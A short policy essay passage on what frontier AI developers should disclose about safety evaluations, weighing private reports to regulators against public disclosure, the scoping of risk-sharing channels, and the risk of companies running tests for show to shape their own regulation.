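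Some findings are dangerous to publish. A study of how well a model helps people make a biological weapon could tell attackers which model to use and what to ask. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, 2026) weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing different kinds of information, either publicly or in private reports to regulators. Private reporting is better for the details of such a study. The developer can still usually tell the public that it ran the test, who checked it and whether the model passed, which is enough to show that the data isn't missing.

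The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, wants channels for sharing risk information to be "precisely scoped" and tailored to specific outcomes. Precision helps companies know what they must do and limits how much private information they hand over. But a channel designed only for known dangers will miss new ones. Adding a short open question, such as what worried the safety team most this year and what it has not been able to study, would take little work.

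The least visible drawback is effort wasted on tests done for show. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies can use technologies meant to protect people to influence how the companies themselves are regulated, and even to get around regulation. It stresses the role of technical expertise in judging whether these technologies work as promised. A regulator without that expertise may mistake a thousand easy tests for diligence. It would learn more by asking how many of the year's tests found a problem and what engineers changed as a result.
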